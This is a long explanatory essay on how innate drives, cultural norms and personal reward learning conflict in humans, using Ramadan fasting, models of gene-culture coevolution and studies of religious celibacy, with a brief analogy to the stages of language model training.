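# When innate drives, cultural norms and personal experience conflict in humans, and what this says about the stages of AI training

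## Innate drives, norms and reward learning, and how to tell when one overrides another

Human behaviour has three main sources. People reliably develop innate drives, such as hunger and the fear of pain, without being taught. They learn cultural norms from the people around them. They also adjust what they do according to their own good and bad results, which is called reward learning. These sources often agree, as when a hungry person goes to lunch at the same time as everyone else, at a place where the food was good last time. Sometimes they conflict, as when a Muslim goes without water until sunset on a hot day, or a driver keeps speeding because it saves time and has never led to a fine. The question in such cases is which source prevails, why, and for how long. The same question arises for AI systems, because developers train them in stages and a later stage can work against what an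 earlier one instilled. People often misread the human cases, which can help answer the question about AI only if they are interpreted correctly.

### The three channels

A channel here is one of three ways a person can acquire a disposition: through genes, by learning from others, or from their own experience. One channel overrides another when they push in opposite directions and the first determines what the person does.

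People inherit innate drives through their genes. *Cultural Incentive Learning* (Rigoli and Lennon, 2025) includes among them attraction to food, water and sexual partners, avoidance of pain, social motives and curiosity. Another example is the dislike of bitterness. Many plant poisons taste bitter, so people who spit out bitter things avoid many poisons. Bitterness is only a rough guide, as Boyd and Richerson point out in *Culture, Adaptation, and Innateness*, because many poisons have no bitter taste, and acorns are bitter but edible once leached. Natural selection determines what a drive makes people seek or avoid, and takes many generations to change it. The body keeps drives such as daily thirst active regardless of social approval.

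A cultural norm is a shared rule about what to do, such as queuing at a bus stop. Children learn norms by watching, by instruction and by correction, and they learn wants as well as rules. In one experiment that Rigoli and Lennon describe, children aged three to five received a plastic disc for each correct answer, but the discs did not improve their performance. After the children saw others receive discs, the discs worked as a reward, even though nobody had paired them with sweets or praise. The children had apparently inferred that their peers wanted discs, and came to want them too.

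*Modelling social norms* lists several things that sustain a norm, including the desire for approval, group identity and the wish to avoid punishment. None of these is necessary for internalised norms, which people follow even when nobody would know about a breach or punish it. *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization* (Deutchman and Yang, 2026) treats internalisation as a matter of degree and looks for three signs of it: people say they act from their own motives, they think the rule is important, and their intentions depend little on who is watching or what others do. Among the 535 participants, rules against harming others were generally the most internalised and mere conventions the least. These results come from a questionnaire, and people who believe they would behave well unobserved may be wrong.

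The speeding driver is an example of reward learning. What a person learns this way depends on their own experience, can change in an afternoon, and usually persists because the results keep coming. Experience teaches people (and rats) what works, but it can also give them new things to want. In a study that Rigoli and Lennon cite to show this, rats learned that a visual cue came before sugar water. The experimenters then gave them the sugar water with lithium chloride, which made them ill and put them off it. The rats still pressed a lever that produced the cue but no food, because they had come to value the cue for itself. So a habit can outlast the reward that created it, even when no norm is involved.

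Culture changes faster than genes on average, and the gap is much larger over long periods. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compared 573 rates of change in the dimensions of human artefacts, such as arrowheads, pots and houses, with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. The typical change over one year was about 2.2% for artefacts and 1.4% for bodies. Over a thousand years it was 42% for artefacts and 6% for bodies. These figures measure artefacts rather than norms, and the average is a poor guide to any one custom because some traditions barely change. Perreault mentions that Japanese smiths made swords by essentially the same steps for nearly 700 years.

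Rigoli and Lennon speculate that customs lag because people copy the majority, which still holds the old values after conditions change and people's own rewards begin to favour new ones. They offer the English textile trade at the start of the Industrial Revolution as a possible case, where a few employers adopted the new machines and a larger number kept to the values of the guilds.

### Two systems of inheritance

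Dual inheritance theory holds that genes and culture are two interacting systems of inheritance, each with its own selection. *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (Henrich and McElreath, 2003) defines culture as information that individuals acquire by social learning, and opens with the Burke and Wills expedition, which set out in 1860 to cross Australia. When their supplies ran out, the explorers ate bread made from nardoo, a fern that local Aboriginal people also ate. They ate what seemed to be enough of it but grew weaker, because nardoo is toxic and hard to digest unless it is prepared properly, and they did not know how to do that. Burke and Wills died. King, the last of the party, survived because the Yantruwanta took him in. Hunger and several months of personal experience in the desert had not given the explorers the knowledge that the Yantruwanta had, which no single Yantruwanta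 person had worked out alone.

The two systems can conflict because a person who depends on copying cannot check most of what they copy. Boyd and Richerson imagine a young Aleut learning to build a kayak. He can try one or two changes but cannot test the whole design, so he does well to build what his father and cousins build. People who trust others in this way pick up bad ideas along with good ones. And since people learn from teachers, friends and strangers as well as from parents, a belief can spread even if those who hold it have fewer children. Mathematical models describe this process and the conditions under which copying is beneficial at all. What a person learns from their own rewards is lost when they die unless somebody copies it.

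### Genetic fitness is not a drive

Genetic fitness is the number of copies of a person's genes passed on, through their own children and through relatives. A person can have high fitness without wanting it. Natural selection gave people motives that tended to raise fitness in the past, such as a liking for sex, a taste for food and attachment to infants, but not a wish to maximise the number of their genes in the next generation.

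Contraception shows why it matters to distinguish a drive from fitness. A couple who have sex regularly but decide not to have children satisfy the sex drive and reduce their fitness, perhaps to what they gain through their relatives' children. If they are following a norm of small families, the norm has overridden fitness but not the sex drive, because the two didn't conflict. A monk who keeps a vow of celibacy does act against the sex drive, but the effect on his fitness depends on what happens to his siblings' children. "Culture overrides biology" describes both cases, so it is better to say which drive was overridden, or that fitness was, and give evidence for that claim.

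### Three tests of an override

To judge a case one needs to know what people do, what they want, and what they do once enforcement or reward stops.

Behaviour is the easiest to measure, provided the count includes everyone the norm applies to. Finding out what people want takes more work. Researchers can ask them, see what they will give up to get it, or measure their bodily responses. It also helps to specify what is wanted, since a person may badly want a glass of water and also want not to have drunk it. Behaviour after enforcement or reward stops is the hardest evidence to get, because someone has to end the enforcement or reward while an observer is present.

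The answers are informative mainly in combination. If people obey but still want the forbidden thing, and take it as soon as the penalty is removed, they were obeying because of the penalty. If they still want it but keep abstaining after the penalty is gone, they have probably internalised the norm, though habit can look similar, as with the rats and their visual cue. The norm has changed the desire itself only if people stop wanting the thing and the desire doesn't return.

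### The tests applied to a religious fast

During the Islamic month of Ramadan, healthy adult Muslims do not eat or drink in daylight, a norm that directly opposes hunger and thirst.

Most people comply, or say they do. Pew Research Center's *Ramadan Observances Set to End* (2012) gives a median of 93% of Muslims across 39 countries and territories. For a closer look, Fleischmann, Sindiani and Korman (2026), in *When hunger and thirst part ways*, questioned 287 fasting Muslims in Israel five times each, from a week before Ramadan to four weeks after it. Eight of them had broken the fast during its first week and ten in the week before the late-Ramadan survey, mostly because of menstruation, when Islamic law exempts women from fasting. The participants also rated the strongest hunger and thirst they had felt on a typical day:

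| | Week before | First week of fast | Fourth week of fast | One week after | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate to strong hunger | 60.7% | 46.7% | 42.0% | 30% | 40.8% |
| Moderate to strong thirst | 48.4% | 57.5% | 53.5% | 30.3% | 37.3% |
| Fluid drunk per day (litres) | 2.33 | 2.30 | 2.29 | 2.43 | 2.53 |

The clear result is for thirst, which rose when the fast began and stayed high. People still did not drink until sunset, so the norm overrode the drive even though they were still thirsty.

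Hunger fell, which is more puzzling. It was lowest a week after Ramadan, when the rule no longer applied, so obedience to the rule can't be the whole explanation. Some bodily adjustment to the new schedule seems likelier. Hunger declined only slightly in 76 non-Muslim controls over the same period. Selen (2025), in *The effect of intermittent fasting on hedonic hunger*, measured how strongly tasty food attracted 122 nutrition students in Türkiye, whether or not they needed it. The average on a five-point scale went from 3.05 before Ramadan to 3.18 in the first week and 3.07 in the last, with no sign that the appeal of food had faded.

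Within a week of the end of Ramadan, the Israeli participants' appetite again peaked at its usual time of day, and their drinking rose above its earlier level. People also regain some of the weight they lost. *Effect of Ramadan Fasting on Weight and Body Composition* (Fernando, Zibellini and colleagues, 2019) pooled 70 publications and found that people were 1.34 kg lighter at the end of the fast but only 0.59 kg lighter two to five weeks later. So the fast left the drives intact. We can't tell from this whether people had internalised the norm, however, because the norm itself lapses when Ramadan ends, and even the most devout go back to eating during the day.

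To test whether people have internalised a norm, we need a place where the norm still holds but no legal penalty enforces it. Some countries punish people for breaking the Ramadan fast. In Kuwait, a person who eats in public during fasting hours risks a fine of up to 100 dinars, a month in jail, or both, as Al Amir reports in *Kuwait warns of 100-dinar fine, jail for public fasting violations*. In Kano, in northern Nigeria, the Islamic police searched restaurants and markets in February 2026 and arrested nine Muslims for eating, according to Citizen Digital's *9 Muslims arrested after being caught eating food during Ramadan fast* (2026). The United States has no such law, yet about four in five Muslims there say they fast. Pew Research Center (2018) splits American Muslims by how much religion matters to them. The share who fast is 92% among those who call it very important, 65% among those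 who call it somewhat important, and 41% among the rest. This decline is what we would expect if conviction were a major reason people fast. Conviction doesn't explain why the last figure is as high as 41%, which probably owes something to family, company and habit, all of which can influence people even where the law does not.

The norm overrides thirst during the daylight hours of one month, among people who adopt it. Many of them would follow it without a legal penalty, and the drive itself does not change.

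### Common errors

The fast also illustrates three recurring mistakes. The most common is to confuse obedience with a change in desire. Someone who isn't thirsty and someone who is thirsty but fasting look the same to an observer, and only their thirst ratings distinguish them.

Another mistake is to forget the people who left or refused. If everyone who can't bear a norm leaves the group, compliance among those who remain will be high. Fleischmann and colleagues enrolled only people who habitually fasted and meant to do so again, and analysed 287 of the 417 who qualified. So the very low rate of fast-breaking they found applies only to committed fasters who also kept answering surveys. Pew's figures cover a broader group, but they don't count people who have given up Islam altogether as Muslims who fail to fast.

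Observers can also easily assume a conflict where the channels agree. The last row of the table shows that people drank about as much per day during Ramadan as before it, because they drank at night. The norm opposes thirst over an hour at midday but hardly conflicts with it over twenty-four hours, so the fast doesn't prove that religion can make people do without water. Other cases contain no conflict over any length of time. If a village forbids a bitter, poisonous berry, then taste, custom and the experience of having tried one all lead people to avoid it, and we can't tell from perfect obedience which influence is strongest.

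### How developers train a language model

A language model is a program that produces text, and developers train it in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection, much of it written by people. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate chosen example answers. Preference training uses pairs of answers, one marked as better than the other, and shifts the model towards the better kind. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a person or a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Everything after pretraining is called post-training, and developers vary the order of its parts and often repeat or mix them. All of these stages normally adjust the same numbers inside the model, so a later stage can weaken or reverse what the model learned in an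 earlier one. The stages correspond only loosely to innate drives, cultural norms and personal experience in humans, not least because pretraining already consists largely of learning from other people.

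## What models of genetic and cultural evolution predict

A norm that lowers genetic fitness can survive if people pass it on to others besides their own children. Biologists and anthropologists have built mathematical models of this process. The models are far simpler than any real society, but they make definite predictions about which harmful norms can spread and how much harm they can do.

### The argument from natural origins

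Natural selection produced the human ability to learn from other people. If what people learned this way had usually lowered their fitness, those who learned less from others would have left more descendants, and selection would have weakened or removed the ability. Since humans still have it, what they learn from each other should generally raise their fitness. *Does Biology Constrain Culture?* (Rogers, 1988) examines this reasoning, which Boyd and Richerson named the "argument from natural origins". If it is right, we can predict what people do by working out what would maximise their fitness, and can ignore how they learned to do it.

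The argument's weak point is the assumption that if the ability to learn is adaptive, each thing people learn with it must be too. Selection can preserve the ability even if some norms are harmful, as long as the useful ones more than make up for them. Boyd and Richerson (1976) made an early version of this reply in *A Simple Dual Inheritance Model of the Conflict Between Social and Biological Evolution*, and developed it in their 1985 book *Culture and the Evolutionary Process*. They give norms their own fitness, defined as how effectively a norm gets passed on. Parents pass genes only to their own children, once, at conception, but people can teach norms to anyone, for decades. So a person who has no children and spends the time teaching other people's children may have low genetic fitness and high cultural fitness. Boyd and Richerson mention celibate priesthoods as a possible example.

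If different behaviours maximise genetic and cultural fitness, selection can't maximise both. In the 1976 model, genes and culture each adjust to the other until changing either one alone wouldn't increase its fitness, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The resulting behaviour generally doesn't maximise genetic fitness. This conflict doesn't arise between two chromosomes in the same body because parents pass them on by the same rule, so whatever helps one helps the other.

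The model supports part of the argument from natural origins. Individual norms can lower genetic fitness, but culture as a whole can't, because genes still control the capacity for culture. One harmful norm therefore disproves the claim that every custom serves fitness, but it is weak evidence about the average custom.

### How costly a norm can be and still spread

Suppose that people who hold a norm have a share *s* fewer children than everyone else, and that all of their children adopt it. The population is stable, so other people just replace themselves. Each of the holders' children then wins over, on average, *a* people of their own generation. If *s* is 0.2, 100 holders leave 80 children who hold the norm. If each of the 80 wins over a quarter of a person on average, there are 20 converts and the total is back to 100. Above that rate the norm spreads. In general a rare norm spreads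 if (1 − *s*)(1 + *a*) is greater than 1, which is the same as:

*a* > *s* / (1 − *s*)

The required conversion rate rises steeply as a norm reduces the number of children its holders have. A 10% reduction requires 0.11 converts per holder, a 50% reduction requires one, and an 80% reduction requires four. The required rate also rises if some children reject the norm. If a tenth of the children in the first example reject it, only 72 are left to recruit others, and each has to convert an average of 0.39 people instead of 0.25.

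The norm keeps spreading until everyone holds it, at least if nobody ever gives it up and a person's chance of converting is *a* times the share of people around them who hold it. When almost everyone holds the norm, the few non-holders have 1.25 times as many children as holders do. But more than a quarter of those children convert, which leaves fewer than 0.94 (1.25 × 0.75) non-holding children for every child of a holder, so the share of non-holders shrinks. In the end, people have a fifth fewer children than they would have had without the norm.

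The formula relies on the holders' children to do the recruiting, so it doesn't apply to people who are celibate all their lives. Celibates have to recruit other people's children. To keep their numbers steady, each needs to recruit one successor on average, or two if half the recruits leave before recruiting anyone.

All this depends on people learning from someone other than their parents. If they didn't, *a* would be zero and any norm that left people with fewer children would eventually disappear. In *Half a century of quantitative cultural evolution*, Fogarty, Kandler and colleagues (2024) trace the first models that separated learning from parents and learning from others to Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman in 1973. They also describe later fieldwork among the Aka, foragers in the Central African Republic, where Hewlett and Cavalli-Sforza estimated that parents were extremely important in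 passing on practical skills. So we should expect few customs that leave people with fewer children among the things people learn mainly at home, and more among those they learn from priests, teachers, officers and friends.

### Why copying need not raise average fitness

The argument so far rests on the assumption that people copy each other. Rogers uses an imaginary species, the snerdwump, to ask how copying evolves. A snerdwump lives in one of two environments and has two possible behaviours, one suited to each. The right behaviour raises its fitness from 1 to 2, and the wrong one lowers it to 0. In each generation, the environment has an 80% chance of being reset at random.

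Some snerdwumps investigate the environment for themselves. They always find the right behaviour, but the effort uses up 90% of the benefit, so their fitness is 1.1 whatever the others do. The rest copy a random member of the previous generation, which costs nothing. While copiers are rare, they nearly always copy someone who investigated. That information is one generation old and has a 20% chance of having escaped a reset, which gives the copier an average fitness of 1.2. As copiers become common they increasingly copy other copiers, and their information gets older. If everyone copied, the information would be worthless and fitness would fall to 1. Rogers' formula gives these values:

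| Share who copy | Fitness of a copier | Fitness of an investigator | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 56% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 90% | 1.02 | 1.10 | 1.03 |

Copying spreads as long as copiers do better than investigators, and stops spreading at 56%, where they do equally well. The average rises slightly at first, but selection carries the population past the peak because each new copier gains from copying while making the information a little more out of date for everyone else. At 56%, the average is back to where it was before anyone copied. So natural selection can produce a capacity for culture that leaves the species no better off. The numbers are extreme, but the result requires only that copying does better than investigating when copying is rare and worse when everyone copies.

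Rogers also calculates the correlation between behaviour and the environment. It is the share of the benefit that an investigator keeps, divided by the share that a copier would get from copying an investigator. Here it is 0.1 divided by 0.2, or 0.5, so a theory that ignored culture would explain only a quarter of the variation in behaviour. The correlation is weakest where learning for oneself uses up most of the benefit and copying uses up little. Rogers suggests that this may be why a simple fitness model successfully predicted which foods Aché foragers in Paraguay would pursue. The food supply may change too fast for tradition to be a good guide, so the foragers probably rely on their own experience. He expects such models to do worse with hunting techniques, which are much harder to work out alone. By the same reasoning, beliefs that nobody can check, such as those about what happens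 after death, should be less constrained by fitness than beliefs about which berries make people ill.

Rogers acknowledges that the snerdwumps are a poor guide to some norms. The benefit of a snerdwump's behaviour does not depend on how many others do it, whereas queuing, for example, is useful only if other people queue.

### Copying selectively

Human culture does seem to have been useful, since people could not have settled in the Arctic without it. Rogers lists several things missing from his model that might explain why culture helped. The snerdwumps in his model copy at random rather than favouring successful individuals or useful behaviour. They never improve what they copy, and they don't investigate more when good evidence is available.

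Changing only the last of these makes a large difference. Suppose that investigating reduces fitness by 30% of the benefit for half of each generation, who happen to find good evidence, and by 150% for the other half. The average reduction is still 90%, so a snerdwump that always investigates still has a fitness of 1.1. If those with good evidence investigate and the rest copy, the average fitness is about 1.4. In the original model the investigators gained nothing from the copiers, so the average returned to 1.1. Here each animal investigates only when it is worth it, and the information stays current enough for the others to use.

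People can also copy selectively. According to *The Intertwined Roles of Genes and Culture in Human Evolution* (Irons, 2009), Boyd and Richerson theorise that people copy whatever is most common, copy successful individuals, and sometimes copy a practice because they can see that it works. People judge the practice itself only in the last case. Someone who copies a rich neighbour may pick up useful farming methods and also the habit of having few children. Selective copying therefore makes culture more useful on average but doesn't remove the harmful parts, which Boyd and Richerson expect to be numerous.

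Irons doubts this. He agrees that today's low birth rates are bad for fitness, but thinks the cause may be evolved motives misfiring in an environment they did not evolve in, which biologists call mismatch. He is also unpersuaded by Boyd and Richerson's example of witchcraft beliefs, because killing supposed witches may benefit the accusers by getting rid of their rivals. He accepts the Gebusi of New Guinea as a convincing case, since they killed so many of their own people as witches that they were close to extinction, but they are one small group.

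His main complaint is that hardly anyone had collected data to test the theory. To separate the two explanations, we need examples of long-standing harmful customs. If a custom lowers fitness only in modern conditions, both explanations fit. If it lowered the fitness of the people who followed it, and not just of their victims, for many generations in a fairly stable environment, mismatch is much less plausible.

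### The genetic leash and its critics

The biologist Edward O. Wilson thought that genes limit how far culture can stray. "The genes hold culture on a leash," he wrote in 1978, adding that the leash is very long (quoted in Metanexus' *Genes and the Adapted Mind*). Lumsden and Wilson (1982), in *Précis of Genes, Mind, and Culture*, describe how this would work. Genes affect how the brain develops, which makes people more likely to choose some things than others. They call these regularities epigenetic rules. The rules influence which customs a society adopts, and over generations selection favours the rules that lead people to choose well.

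Wilson used colour as an example in a radio discussion published as Maddox, Wilson and colleagues (1984), *Genes, Mind and Culture*. The eye and brain divide the continuous spectrum into four basic colours, and speakers of twenty languages tended to place their colour words near the middle of these four areas. In experiments in New Guinea, people who started with few colour words took twice as long to learn invented words that fell on the boundaries.

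Genetic biases that people already have affect what they learn immediately, but new ones take much longer to evolve. Wilson estimated that some genetic evolution of the mind could occur in thirty or forty generations, or about a thousand years. A harmful norm that spreads through friends and teachers can take over a society long before that, so only existing biases could hold it back.

Anthony Quinton, a philosopher on the same programme, objected that nothing could refute the theory. Epigenetic rules can be rigid or leave people entirely free to choose, and Lumsden and Wilson count even complete indifference as something the genes prescribe. Quinton compared this to saying that the police determine the writing of nature poetry because they do nothing to stop it. The geneticist John Turner asked for predictions. He said that visitors come to the back door in the north of England and to the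 front door in the south, and asked when the theory would attribute such a difference to genes. Wilson answered that it would if there were substantial genetic variation in a strong bias, which was hard to establish at the time. He added that the theory already predicted patterns of diversity across cultures. That reply is fair only if someone measures the bias separately. Quinton's objection stands if we infer the bias from the custom and then use it to explain the custom.

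The anthropologist William Durham gave more weight to people's own judgement. In 1979 he held, as Rogers notes, that culture must raise fitness on average if the capacity for it evolved by natural selection. His later book *Coevolution* (1991) is more careful. It argues that people choose among customs according to their values, many of them learned, and that these values usually favour what is good for survival and reproduction, but not always. Durham distinguishes five ways in which genes and culture can be related, which he calls modes:

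- Genes influence which customs people adopt, as with colour words.
- Customs change which genes selection favours, as when dairying favoured adults who could digest milk.
- People choose customs that raise their fitness.
- Customs spread that make no difference to fitness.
- Customs persist that lower fitness, which Durham calls opposition.

He expects opposition mostly where some people impose a custom on others, or where those who follow it can't see the harm. The Fore of New Guinea, for instance, ate their dead relatives as an act of mourning, which spread a fatal brain disease called kuru. Because kuru can take decades to appear, they had no easy way to connect it to the custom.

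On Wilson's view, the first question about a harmful custom is whether people have a measurable bias against it, since such a bias should make the custom hard to teach and quick to disappear. On Durham's view, it matters more who chose the custom and whom it harms. A custom that people freely adopt, even though it clearly leaves them with fewer children than they want, would be hard to explain on his view.

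### How small biases can produce strong customs

Models of iterated learning suggest that a custom found in nearly every society may not reflect a strong innate preference. In these models, each person learns from someone who learned in the same way, as in a game of Chinese whispers. The models are mostly about language, but the mathematics applies to anything people pass on this way.

Griffiths and Kalish (2007), in *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, assume that learners are Bayesian. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, which is how probable each possible belief seems before any evidence, and revises it using the evidence. In their simplest example, each learner hears one remark about one object from the previous learner and then adopts one of two languages, A or B. The languages agree about half of all objects, so half of the remarks give no evidence of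 which language the speaker uses. Speakers also make mistakes 5% of the time. The prior probability of A is 60%.

The outcome then depends on how learners choose between languages. Samplers choose each language in proportion to how likely they think it is, so one who thinks language A is 70% likely adopts it 70% of the time. Maximisers always adopt the language they think is more likely.

| | Samplers | Maximisers |
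|---|---|---|
| Chance of switching to A after hearing a speaker of B | 36% | 52.5% |
| Chance of switching to B after hearing a speaker of A | 24% | 2.5% |
| Long-run chance that a learner speaks A | 60% | 95% |

Among samplers, the long-run figure equals the prior, whichever language the first person spoke. Griffiths and Kalish prove that this holds for sampling in general, as long as a chain can get from any language to any other. The first speaker's influence fades with each step, while every new learner brings the same prior. In this example, a chain that starts with B already has a 59% chance of having reached A by the fifth learner.

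Among maximisers, the same mild preference leads to 95% speaking A in the long run. When a remark is uninformative, a maximiser falls back on the prior and always picks A, so at every step B loses more than half of its learners while A loses hardly any. The strength of the preference barely matters, and a prior of 51% or 90% leads to the same 95%. The result depends more on how informative the remarks are. If the languages agreed about only a tenth of objects, the long-run figure for maximisers would be 76%, while samplers would still end up at 60%. If the languages never agreed and speakers never made mistakes, whichever language came first would last for ever with either kind of learner.

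Dowman, Kirby and Griffiths, in *Innateness and Culture in the Evolution of Language*, show the same effect with regular grammar. Each language in their model has four meanings and four ways of expressing each. A fully regular language treats all four meanings alike, as if every English verb formed its past tense with "-ed". The learners are maximisers with a weak preference for regularity, and their prior gives the fully regular languages a combined probability of 2.3%. These languages make up 58% of the long-run outcome when each learner hears ten examples, and 84% when each hears only three. Fewer examples favour regularity because a learner can pick up a general rule from one example of it, but has to hear an exception to learn it.

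This also explains which exceptions survive. The ten most common English verbs are all irregular in the past tense, and in a version of the model where some meanings come up more often than others, the expressions for frequent meanings are the most likely to stay irregular. A norm that goes against what people readily learn might last in the same way if the community repeats it so often that everyone grows up hearing it.

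It is unclear which kind of learner people resemble. Griffiths and Kalish note that people in experiments often choose in proportion to the probabilities, which suggests they are closer to the sampler. Both results also assume a single line of identical learners. *Interindividual Variation Refuses to Go Away* (2021) reviews work finding that stronger biases tend to prevail in chains that mix learners with different biases, so a minority with a firm preference could have a disproportionately large influence.

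The prior also differs from an innate drive, because it includes everything that makes one belief easier to adopt than another, such as limits on memory and what the learner already knows from elsewhere. Griffiths and Kalish therefore warn against reading it as a set of inborn rules about language. If a custom drifts in the same direction in many societies, the learners probably share a bias, but that bias may come from experience.

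A genetic bias may never need to be strong. *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (2017) describes simulations in which genes and language evolve together. In one, everybody starts out able to learn only one type of language, and in another nobody starts with a preference. In both, the population ends up with a very weak innate bias, and almost everyone speaks the same type of language. Once culture magnifies a weak bias, a stronger one brings little further advantage, so selection does not maintain it. People in such a population could learn the other type quite easily if someone taught it to them.

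## Checking that a norm really lowers genetic fitness: celibacy and fertility decline

A norm conflicts with genetic fitness only if people who follow it leave fewer copies of their genes to later generations than they would have without it. Lifelong celibacy and the modern preference for small families both need checking, even though they look like obvious cases. A childless person's relatives can make up the difference by having more children, and a small family can in principle lead to more great-grandchildren than a large one.

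### Counting descendants

It is safer to measure genetic fitness by counting grandchildren, and great-grandchildren if the records allow it, than by counting children alone. Parents with eight children may be unable to feed them all, or to give them the land they need to marry.

The count also has to include relatives. A man shares half of his genes with his child and, on average, a quarter with a nephew or niece. If he gives up two children of his own, he breaks even only if what he does leads his brothers and sisters to have four more children than they otherwise would. Biologists call this total, weighted by relatedness, inclusive fitness.

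The calculation is different for his parents. Each grandchild carries a quarter of their genes, whichever son is the father, so two extra grandchildren are enough to replace the two they lost. If his brothers have three extra children, his parents gain from his celibacy while he loses, so it matters who decided he would be celibate.

The hardest part is working out what would have happened otherwise. Families that send a son to a monastery may be richer or more devout than their neighbours, or have more sons, so a fair comparison is with families that could have sent a son but didn't.

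### Monks and their families in western China

Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2022) made such a count in *Religious celibacy brings inclusive fitness benefits*, studying Amdo Tibetans who farm and herd yaks and sheep in Gansu province. Until recently, parents there commonly sent a son to the local monastery for life. According to The Conversation's *Celibacy*, up to one boy in seven historically became a monk. The researchers surveyed 530 households in 21 villages and reconstructed family trees covering 3,591 living and 3,378 dead people, including 268 living monks.

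Men with a monk brother had 1.75 times as many children as men whose brothers were all laymen, and about as many as men with no brothers. This suggests that a monk helps his brothers mainly by not competing with them. Monks don't inherit from their parents, and the eldest son, who usually takes over the household, seldom becomes a monk. The wives of monks' brothers had their first child 1.3 years earlier than other women. Monks' sisters had no more children than other women, although that comparison included only 174 women.

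The result for fathers is more important, because the number of grandchildren reflects both the monk's childlessness and his brothers' extra children. Fathers with a monk son had 1.15 times as many grandchildren as fathers without one.

Micheletti and colleagues also built a model to find out when natural selection would favour celibacy. In the first version, the monk only abstains, and selection never favours this because the chance to reproduce that he gives up can go to any man in the area, not just his brothers. In the second version, he also makes his brothers more successful. If he loses *c* and his brothers gain *b*, his parents benefit whenever *b* is greater than *c*. The condition for the monk himself to benefit is stricter and depends on how many men move away before marrying. If all of them do, *b* must be more than twice *c*. The benefit also shrinks as monks become more common,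 since having a monk for a brother is less of an advantage when a man's rivals have one too. The model therefore predicts that some men will be monks but never most of them, and that there will be more monks where parents decide. In Gansu, boys entered the monastery between the ages of seven and ten, so the decision was largely their parents'.

### The objection about families with one son

von Pein, Harper and Zietsch (2023), in *No evidence that religious celibacy confers inclusive fitness benefits*, objected that the benefit to brothers is too small. Suppose a couple have two sons. If both marry, the couple can expect twice the average man's number of children as grandchildren. If one becomes a monk, they get 1.75 times the average from the other, which is less. With three sons they would gain, since two brothers at 1.75 make 3.5 instead of 3, but the government has limited families there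 to three children since the late 1980s, and few have three boys.

They also objected that the comparison between fathers included men with only one son, who would hardly ever send him to a monastery. They asked Micheletti and colleagues, who had withheld part of the data to protect the villagers' privacy, to repeat the analysis for men with at least two sons.

Micheletti, Ge and colleagues (2023) did so in *Studying human culture with small datasets and evolutionary models*. The table compares the new results with the old ones. A ratio above 1 means the monk's relatives had more descendants.

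| Who was compared | Number of men | Ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men with a monk brother and men with lay brothers (children) | 934, including only sons | 1.75 | 1.39 to 2.20 |
| The same, first-born with exactly one younger brother (children) | 134 | 1.59 | 1.12 to 2.27 |
| Fathers with at least one child (grandchildren) | 2,269 | 1.15 | 1.04 to 1.27 |
| Fathers with at least one son (grandchildren) | 1,195 | 1.16 | 1.01 to 1.33 |
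| Fathers with at least two sons (grandchildren) | 236 | 1.14 | 0.86 to 1.51 |

The last row is the fairest test, and it is inconclusive. The estimate barely changed, which counts against the idea that one-son families had produced the original result. But with so few men, the data are consistent with anything from 14% fewer grandchildren to 51% more.

The reply also weakened the argument about two sons, which assumes that both would have had an average number of children. In this sample, first-born men with lay brothers had 1.08 children on average and their younger brothers only 0.45. Two lay sons therefore had 1.53 children between them, and a first-born son whose brother is a monk needs only 1.42 times as many children as usual to match them. The estimate of 1.59 is higher, but its interval extends well below 1.42. The younger brothers had also had less time to have children by the time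 of the survey, so 0.45 probably understates how many children the monks gave up.

Micheletti and colleagues add that if the practice has settled at the level that suits parents best, fathers of monks should have no advantage, because sending one more son would bring no further gain. This is correct, but it makes the theory harder to test, since an advantage and no difference would both fit it. Only a clear loss would count against it, and 236 fathers are too few to rule out a moderate loss. The evidence from Gansu is good enough to reject the assumption that a monk's celibacy must leave his parents with fewer grandchildren, but not to establish that they have more.

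*Having a monk in the family and all-cause mortality*, a seven-year study of the same people, found that older people with a monk in the household were less likely to die during the study. That may make the practice attractive to parents, but living longer in old age adds to their fitness only if it helps their children or grandchildren.

### Where celibacy occurs

If families use celibacy to reduce competition among their children, it should be most common where that competition is most expensive. Šaffa, Sherbaji and Mace (2026) looked for this pattern in *Religious celibacy is linked to marriage and wealth transmission practices*, which covers 352 societies, 51 of which had some form of lifelong religious celibacy. They predicted that monks would be more common where the groom's family pays for a marriage, and nuns where the bride's family pays.

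Celibacy was clearly less likely in societies where men have several wives. The other results were in the predicted direction but less certain. The estimated probabilities were 93% that payments by the groom's side are associated with monks, 76% that payments by the bride's side are associated with nuns, and 89% that celibacy is more likely where families hand down land. Buddhist and Christian societies accounted for most of the pattern. The researchers coded celibacy as absent if an ethnography did not mention it, so they probably missed some cases.

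The theory predicts which sex should be celibate, which is an advantage over the explanation that religion demands sacrifice. But the study did not count anyone's descendants, and parents who wanted to keep a farm in one piece would produce the same geographic pattern whether or not doing so raised their fitness.

### Institutions that imitate the family

People tend to make sacrifices for relatives, but they can recognise relatives only by indirect signs, such as having grown up together, looking alike and using words like "brother". An organisation can reproduce these signs among strangers. Anthropologist Hector Qirko took this idea from work on soldiers and applied it to celibacy. *Altruistic Celibacy, Kin-Cue Manipulation, and the Development of Religious Institutions* (Qirko, 2004) predicts that institutions demanding celibacy will make their members live close together, dress them alike,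 use family terms, recruit the young and discourage contact with real relatives.

He checked the prediction on a standard sample of 186 societies. He found institutional celibacy in 41 settings, 26 of them outside the family. Most of those 26 showed the expected practices, though he says the descriptions are often sketchy. He also gives historical examples. Burmese monks shaved their heads and wore robes so alike that each robe needed a small dark dot to tell it from the others. A monk whose relatives could not afford his ordination called his sponsor "my father" or "my mother". Under the rule of Saint Benedict, abbots read the letters that parents sent to their sons.

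It is hard to know how much these practices contribute to celibacy. Boarding schools and armies also put young people in uniform and separate them from their families, but they don't produce lifelong celibates. A stronger test would be to check whether similar monasteries keep more of their monks when they use more of these practices.

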